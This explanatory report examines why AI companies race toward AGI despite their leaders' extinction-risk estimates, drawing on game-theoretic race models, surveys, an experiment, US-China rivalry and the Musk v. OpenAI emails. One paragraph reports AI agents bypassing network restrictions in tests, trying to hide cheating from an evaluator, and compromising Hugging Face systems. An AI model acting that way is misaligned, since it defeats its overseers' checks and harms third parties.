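# Why AI Developers Race Despite Extinction Risk: Competition, Money, Status and the Fear of Death

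## What is the puzzle, and what are the candidate answers?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as competent as a human in every kind of mental work that matters. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are all trying to build it. Many researchers expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, to follow soon afterwards, because designing AI is itself mental work and a better system would be better at it. Leaders at all four companies have publicly stated or endorsed the view that this technology could wipe out humanity or wreck its civilisation, yet they continue to build it and compete to build it faster.

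Even people who doubt the warnings can find the race strange. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* is sceptical that AGI will kill everyone, but still compares the companies to a neighbour who announces that a home chemistry experiment may help to cure cancer or may level the apartment block. Anyone would call the police, whatever they thought of the neighbour's chemistry. The puzzle is why a neighbour who believed the experiment might level the block would carry on.

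### What developers have said

The warnings began before the companies existed. Shane Legg said in a 2009 talk, a year before co-founding DeepMind, that a machine well above human level could design still more powerful machines, and that "we have almost no idea how to deal with this". In February 2015, months before the founding of OpenAI, its future chief executive Sam Altman wrote in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) quoted him as expecting AI to "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and adding that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". In the same interview, he said that a US president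 should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

On 30 May 2023, a large group of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about AI, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. An announcement from that day, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, also lists executives from Microsoft and Google and notes that Meta was absent.

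Amodei has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in 2025 he told a reporter there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

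The bluntest statements came from staff in September 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts how, over the preceding months, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had bypassed network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and security tests, tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. His post drew more than 110 million views.

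Colleagues who had not resigned backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of that within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at at least 10% and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates the technology or coordinates a slowdown, and that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind,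 estimated about 50%, with no time frame. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

People in the field call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures are not directly comparable. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years, Amodei's is for a civilisation-scale disaster that some or most people might survive, and Williams's applies only to a world without regulation or coordination. Secondary sources also disagree about Hinton's estimate. Axios gives it as 10 to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives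 it as 50%. Axios also points out that, inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. So it would be a mistake to average these numbers or to read much into the difference between 10 and 20%. The puzzle remains, though, because if the speakers are sincere, they are working on something they consider far more dangerous than any aircraft a regulator would allow to take off.

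Many of them would also like to go slower. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. It says that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In September Amodei wrote that the whole industry must slow down.

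Race dynamics is the usual name for that pressure on each developer to move faster or take less care because rivals are doing so. It mostly affects capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, rather than work that makes them safer.

### What other AI researchers expect

Company insiders may not be typical of the wider field. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the version of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance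 to outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific association for AI, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take that survey. He declined, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. Wording does seem to matter. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and found little concern about an existential threat. Both findings can be right, because a researcher may put extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still worry more, day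 to day, about misinformation or surveillance. Results also depend on who answers. When organisers put a version of the 2023 question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer fell between 40 and 60%.

Those answers from 2023 predate most of what AI can now do. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey series mentions a 2024 round whose results are still to come. More recent figures come from a different group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members forecast the course of AI in repeated rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of 19 May to 10 June 2026, and gives medians but not the number of experts who answered. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked this for a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is a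 capable assistant to human workers, and for a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Part of the fivefold difference in the later columns must reflect how capable the systems become, not just the speed of progress. But optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed in their written comments that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. If they are right, haste is itself dangerous and needs a separate explanation.

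In the latest poll, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November).

### What would count as an explanation

The reasons people give for what they do may have little to do with what keeps them doing it. In the rest of this report, a driver is a factor without which the race would be clearly slower, safer or absent if everything else stayed the same, whether or not anyone names it as a reason. A motive can be real, strongly felt and widely shared and still not be a driver, because other motives would keep the race about as fast and dangerous without it.

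The test can miss motives that matter. If the hope of profit and the hope of fame would each be enough to keep a founder at work, removing either one alone would change nothing, and a careless reader would conclude that neither matters. So one also has to imagine removing motives in pairs.

Why people entered the field, why they continue, and why they hurry are also separate questions. Hassabis has recalled that DeepMind's founders thought of AGI in 2010 as a 20-year project, so fear that a rival was about to release a better model can hardly be why they started. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and held similar fears, but one left and the other stayed, so such fears alone don't determine whether someone continues. A person can also have excellent reasons to build AGI eventually without having any reason to build it this year.

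Motives also operate at different levels. A researcher, a founder, a company, an investor and a state can all push the race along for different reasons, and a motive that explains one may be irrelevant to another. A company has no curiosity or fear of dying, though the people who run it may have both. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official as saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", a reason that has nothing to do with the private hopes of a laboratory's founder. The result of the removal test also depends on the level at which a motive is removed. Coxon's resignation removed one researcher's motives from the race, and Anthropic carried on, but removing the same motive from every founder and investor at once might have a very different result.

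### The mortality hypothesis

Most discussions of the race consider only competition and money. A contributor to LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, has proposed a more personal explanation. The contributor observes that capability researchers do not want to die either, and claims that even the most optimistic of them admit the danger is above zero. To explain why they take the risk anyway, the contributor grants that the economic incentives are huge but suspects a deeper cause.

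The LessWrong author cites a passage by the popular essayist Tim Urban as evidence. Urban first wants humanity to take its time and be extremely cautious about AI, because millions of years of human life may depend on it. Then he thinks about "not dying", and future generations start to seem less important because they do not exist yet. What seems unbearable is dying just before someone finds the cure. From this the LessWrong author infers a "nothing to lose" attitude. Ageing will kill everyone now alive anyway, but a superintelligence might deliver life extension, meaning medicine that slows or reverses ageing so that people live far longer. For a person who sees the choice that way, gambling on AI replaces a certain death with a possible one. The author adds that if a cure for ageing came before superintelligence, developers would have a long life to lose and so a reason to be careful.

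A commenter replied that there is no evidence that the wish to stop ageing is the psychological driver of the race, and that humanity shows no inclination to make ageing a priority anyway. The author conceded the first point, calling the idea speculation, and said that evidence would be very hard to get because wanting to live forever is taboo and people avoid admitting to it. That may be true, but developers would be silent about the motive whether they were hiding it or did not have it, so their actions will have to count for more as evidence than their silence.

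The hypothesis also combines two ideas that need different evidence. The first is a conscious wish to live much longer. A developer believes that advanced AI is the most likely way to achieve this, and hurries so as not to miss it. This is Urban's reasoning, and it depends on a belief about what AI can do for medicine. The second is an unconscious defence. According to terror management theory, a psychological theory, much human striving protects people from the knowledge that they will die, often through symbolic immortality, the sense of outlasting death through works, fame, descendants or a cause. A developer with this motive might find that defence in building the most important machine in history, yet have no interest in life extension and sincerely deny thinking about death at all. A cure for ageing ought to calm the first developer, but it is much less clear that it would calm the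 second.

### The rival explanations

None of the other candidates excludes the mortality hypothesis, or excludes the rest.

- Competition between companies: a developer that slows down alone expects a less careful rival to overtake it, so that restraint costs it its position and makes nobody safer.
- Competition between states works in the same way one level up, with governments unwilling to restrain their own companies for fear that another country will take the lead.
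- Money: founders, employees and investors stand to gain enormous sums if their company succeeds, while the whole of humanity shares the losses from a catastrophe.
- Status and power: whoever builds AGI first could expect a place in history and, perhaps, a great deal of control over what happens next.
- Curiosity: the problem is among the most interesting in science, and some people would work on it whatever the consequences.
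- Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, would make extinction look like less of a loss to those who hold it.
- Misjudgement: developers may underestimate the danger, or may state a high probability without feeling its weight when they decide what to do.

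## Can competition explain the risk-taking by itself?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that no developer slows down alone because of competitive pressure. This explanation is appealing because it doesn't require greed, vanity or fear of death. The race can be reckless even if every developer in it is sensible and sincerely worried. Researchers have turned the explanation into models precise enough to work through by hand, which show how much competition explains and where other assumptions are needed.

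### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner, whose AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

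A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum called μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

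Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, since nobody knew how hard the problem was.) All n teams start at the same safety level s, which is the probability that the winner succeeds rather than causing a disaster. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, where e is the difference in value to the team between its own success and a rival's. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The team gains by lowering safety as long as se/μ exceeds 1/n, so it stops gaining at s = μ/(en). This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster there is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

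More teams and more enmity both raise the danger, as one would expect. The effect of information is stranger. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
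| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it will seldom win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams, so it takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrow. On this account, publishing test scores that show two companies nearly tied could itself be dangerous.

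Adding teams does not always increase the risk. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat four others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

### Two labs and the price of losing

A smaller example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the enmity figure. Two labs can each be careful or fast. A careful winner has a 5% chance of causing disaster, and a fast winner has a 20% chance. If both labs move at the same speed, each is equally likely to win, but a lab that is fast alone wins 90% of the time. Winning without disaster is worth 1, surviving a rival's win is worth 0.5 (an enmity of 0.5), and disaster is worth 0.

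If both labs are careful, each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), which is 0.7125. A lab that goes fast alone can expect 0.9 × 0.8 from winning and 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5 from losing, for a total of 0.7675. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation, and each is the value to the lab making the choice.

| This lab's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.7125 | 0.455 |
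| Fast | 0.7675 | 0.60 |

Each lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast. Each ends up with 0.60 instead of the 0.7125 it would have if both were careful, and the chance of disaster is 20% instead of 5%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting but both would be better off if neither did. One-sided restraint looks especially hopeless. If one lab turns careful while the other stays fast, the chance of disaster falls only from 20% to 18.5%, and the careful lab's prospects fall from 0.60 to 0.455. Given those figures, even a decent director who is frightened of disaster could choose to go fast.

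If the value of losing rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the technology, the risks and the odds stay the same, mutual care becomes stable, because each lab gets 0.855 and would get only 0.796 by rushing alone. Mutual haste remains stable too, because a lab that slows down alone drops from 0.72 to 0.671. Which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do. With these odds, mutual care becomes stable once losing is worth about 0.645, and mutual haste stops being stable only above about 0.95.

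So the whole result depends on how bad it is to lose, which the model takes as given. A chief executive might put a low value on losing because it would bankrupt the company, give a rival the credit, or let a dictatorship win. A person who mainly wanted to be alive when AI cures ageing might put a high value on it, since a rival's cure would work just as well. Competition makes developers who want to win hurry, but their preference for winning has to come from something else, such as money, pride or politics.

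### If the players may also stop

In both of these models, somebody always builds the AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, adds the option of not building. If both sides pause, each gets a payoff of 0. A side that builds alone causes doom with probability p and wins with probability 1 − p. If the other side has paused, building is therefore worse than pausing when the probability of doom times its badness exceeds the probability of winning times its value. For someone who considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good, this is true when p is above 10%.

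Above that point the race becomes a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will, and otherwise prefers to build. Unlike in the two-lab example, the switching point doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because a side that pauses when its rival also pauses has not lost. Several developers put the chance of doom at 10% or higher. If they also think extinction would be much worse than victory would be good, they would have no reason to break a pause they trusted their rivals to keep.

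That last condition may not hold. A commenter on the essay pointed out that, for an individual leader, winning could mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Winning might then be as good for that leader as doom is bad, which would raise the switching point to 50%. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't consider life extension, but that the heads of AI labs may well do so.

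Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued for beating China to superintelligence, objected that any arms-control deal would be unstable because breaking it would be too easy and the reward too great. But in a stag hunt, a side that trusts the other to keep the deal has no wish to break it. The remaining problem is knowing what the other side is doing, which is quite difficult with AI.

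Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model of two states that either pause or race, in which racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it matters that their model does not always support a pause. When the two states are almost level and each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, both race. When catastrophe looks bad enough, both pause of their own accord. In between, under some conditions both would like to pause but don't trust each other, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

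A smaller advantage for the winner and some doubt about whether anybody can build superintelligence both leave more room for a pause, though Roussel and colleagues concede that this room currently looks limited. Their model depends on how much harm governments think a catastrophe would do, so rational players can keep racing simply because they think the danger is small. This makes it hard to separate the effects of competition from those of misjudgement.

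### People in a race experiment

The reasoning so far is about rational players, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company competing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

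Unsafe play also earned more each round. Against a safe opponent it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for safe play, and against an unsafe opponent it earned 2, compared with 0.6. But it also risked a setback that wiped out the player's earnings. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90% depending on the group. Only players who won or tied faced this risk.

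The researchers preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely under a 90% cap than under a 60% cap, and that a person's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was practically identical under the two caps. The researchers added the 10% group later, and their results for it are inconsistent. According to a caption, there was less unsafe play in this group than under the higher caps, but the regressions show a non-significant tendency towards more.

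The findings on competition come from post hoc analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. In the fullest regression, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 for a player who had played safe in the previous round and was at an average position in the race. Leaving out the player's first-round choice raised the coefficient to 0.640 (p = 0.001). Players who opened with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later (0.217, p < 0.1). Measured risk preference did not predict unsafe choices.

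The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without the control for the first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, a lead went with slightly more unsafe play, because an interaction term of +0.466 outweighs the negative coefficient. The opponent effect is better supported but still uncertain, since it falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of model the researchers had preregistered. All these figures are associations, since each player's choices also shaped the opponent's earlier ones.

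In a nine-round game against an opponent who always plays safe, a player needs just one unsafe move to take the whole prize. That move carries a 10% risk of a setback but is worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Frequent unsafe play under a 90% cap therefore doesn't show that competition made people act irrationally, either.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about what drives the race is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the private risk and kept the competition constant, so their data cannot show how much unsafe play would have disappeared without an opponent. Some might well have remained, because Unsafe paid better in every round. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the losers of the race. The participants came from an online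 panel, 44% of them from South Africa, and played for small sums. The experiment makes it believable that people match a rival's recklessness even when they have no particular taste for risk, but other evidence is needed to establish whether the heads of AI companies do so.

### "If we do not, someone worse will"

Company leaders, who rarely talk about equilibria, tend to argue that if their company stopped, someone worse would build the technology anyway. *The AI Race*, an essay on a personal website, quotes Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reasoning similarly about dropping unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

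Competition justifies building a system only if someone else is about to build much the same thing. That is now plausible, since at least four well-funded companies are in the race. For a single employee, it is almost certain that the work will continue without them, as it did at Anthropic after Coxon resigned. It is less clear that a leading company would be replaced so quickly, because rivals match the leader's pace and the next best system may be months behind. Delay also has some value if safety researchers can use the time.

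The argument that another developer will build advanced AI anyway also requires that developer to be less careful. Each company can sincerely believe this of its rivals, but the least careful company is wrong, and none has said that it is the least careful.

In the Armstrong model, joining the race changes how the other companies behave, and most of the difficulty comes from the usually unspoken assumption that it doesn't. When capabilities are public, how much care the leader takes depends on its lead over the runner-up. A conscientious company just behind the leader therefore makes the leader more reckless, and if it withdrew, the leader would have room to take more care. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. Whatever Anthropic has since done for safety, its founding gave OpenAI a strong new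 competitor.

Defenders of Anthropic could fairly answer that the model leaves out the good they think a careful company can do. The model's teams all have the same values, and none of them publishes safety research that others can use, lobbies for regulation or shames a competitor into testing its products. A careful company might do enough of this to outweigh the competitive pressure it adds. But that claim needs evidence about the company's effect on others, and the argument that somebody else will build the technology isn't such evidence. That argument also doesn't explain why a company would move faster than its rivals force it to.

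### The United States and China

The same argument is stronger between countries, because no government above them could make both stop. The 2024 report of a US congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the report alongside President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

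Such statements rest on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI can do AI research, the leading country will pull further ahead every month until it can easily disarm its opponents. If so, losing is nearly as bad as disaster, which is the condition that makes both sides go fast in the two-lab example. But the doctrine also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. Many of the developers doubt this, so they cannot use the doctrine to argue that losing is nearly as bad as disaster without explaining why the winner would still be in charge.

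*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues more generally against an American race to superintelligence, because an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to make the race extremely dangerous. It adds that preserving a broad technological lead over China, the dominant aim in US politics, does not require such a race.

It is also doubtful that China is running the same race. Worry that it is dates from 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. But according to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require.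 Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) likewise conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) denies that the contest is a race or that it is worth running.

The evidence better supports the claim that Chinese companies are not racing at full speed than the claim that they are uninterested in AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Transformer describes Chinese investment as a fraction of the Western total, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. But US export controls have kept the most advanced chips from China since 2022, so Chinese firms' modest spending might reflect limited supply more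 than limited interest. Published plans also would not reveal a secret programme.

American companies have had their own reasons to talk about a race with China. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". These speakers may have been sincere, and their claims may be true, but because the claims also served their interests, how often executives mention China is poor evidence of how much it influences what they do.

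*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that the rhetoric of a race is itself dangerous, partly because it creates an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance. In his 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI may at some point allow a leader to make its advantage permanent (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). But he argues that the story of a US-China race to that point comes almost entirely from the West, that the real race is between American companies, and that the story could be self-fulfilling. The Cambridge essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* also argue that the story could be self-fulfilling.

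In the two-lab example, talk could do this in two ways. When losing is worth 0.8, care and haste are both stable, so a lab that constantly hears that its rival is rushing will rush too, even though the technology and the stakes haven't changed. Talk can also change how people see the stakes. If enough speeches about foreign domination push the perceived value of losing below 0.645, mutual care is no longer stable, even between sides that trust each other.

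Talk of an AI race has so far been a self-fulfilling prophecy only in the United States, where its effect on policy is clear. Arbel and Tokson describe how the administration rescinded safety reporting requirements for AI companies and then issued a plan, titled "Winning the Race", that called for removing barriers to innovation. The evidence for an effect in China is mostly anecdotal. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance had made it harder to argue for safety guardrails in China. But by March 2026, after nine years of American race talk, China had still not committed to AGI.

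If the rivalry with China ended tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would still be trying to beat each other, but the US government would lose its best excuse for not restraining them. The rivalry therefore probably weakens regulation, which speeds up the current race. It cannot have started the race, because two of these companies existed before the US government became alarmed about China in 2017.

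### The first entrant

Competition between companies cannot have started the race either. In the Armstrong model, a single team takes every precaution because it has no rivals. It still builds the AI, but only because the model includes no other option. The model assumes that success has a value of 1 and does not explain why anyone would want it.

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. When there are few firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above a critical number, they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. A founder could therefore enter a nearly empty field for what looked like good reasons, then keep racing after new competitors had removed those reasons.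 This is consistent with executives saying they would prefer to slow down but not doing so, but it doesn't explain the original reasons for entering.

DeepMind's founding is hard to explain by competition alone. Legg had already given his warning when he co-founded the company, and the founders estimated that AGI was 20 years away, so no rival was about to overtake them. They may have feared that somebody careless would eventually build it, and that fear can be as strong as the fear of an existing rival. But 20 years leaves time to study safety, warn governments or press for rules, so people who respond by starting to build AGI themselves must also want something from it.

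## How much of it is about money?

People who blame the race on money may mean that founders want to be rich, that companies must promise investors large returns to raise capital, or that researchers go wherever the pay is highest. These claims need different evidence. A founder who doesn't care about wealth may still have investors to satisfy, and a researcher can change employers for a better salary without speeding up AI progress overall.

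The best evidence about founders comes from Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. It put on record emails and a private journal that the writers had not expected outsiders to read. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission and enriching themselves. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided whether the accusations were true. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal.

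### A nonprofit that needed billions

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation of court exhibits on LessWrong. Altman suggested a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later he proposed giving researchers a salary and shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build". So the founders expected money to distort researchers' judgement, and tried to design the organisation to prevent it.

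Musk had doubts about OpenAI's structure from the start, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. But his draft opening for the launch announcement described OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

The cost of computing changed the founders' minds about the nonprofit structure in 2017. OpenAI (2024) has published emails from that year, selected to support its side of the dispute. In June, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told the others they needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI, within two months. In July he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus running costs, and guessed that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. The next day, Brockman noted that Musk thought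 a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk.

On 11 August, OpenAI's system beat some of the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, reports that Sutskever also traced the discussions of a for-profit company to that victory, although Brockman's note shows that the discussions had begun a month earlier. The win gave the founders evidence that more computing power produced better AI, and a result to show investors.

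Donors were unlikely to pay for OpenAI's next stage. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments". Musk had apparently complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far.

But how much capital OpenAI needed depended on its goals. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal that it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster at that point. The billions were for keeping up with Google in later years. Sutskever's July plan called for the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". A laboratory that only wanted to study how to make AI safe could have managed with much less. OpenAI needed so much capital because it had decided to compete for the lead, so the need for capital cannot explain that decision.

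Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December, he told the remaining founders that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant to Google. He wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns.

### The fight over equity and control

When OpenAI's founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold 50 to 60% of the shares. Local News Matters describes a proposal that would have given Musk a bare majority and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. According to OpenAI, Musk said that he didn't care about the equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He may therefore have wanted a fortune mainly to pay for the city.

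Musk's own email is less extreme than OpenAI's summary of it. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly and he would eventually have 25% of the influence on a board of 16. Altman gave jurors a more alarming account, saying Musk had suggested that control should perhaps pass to Musk's children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

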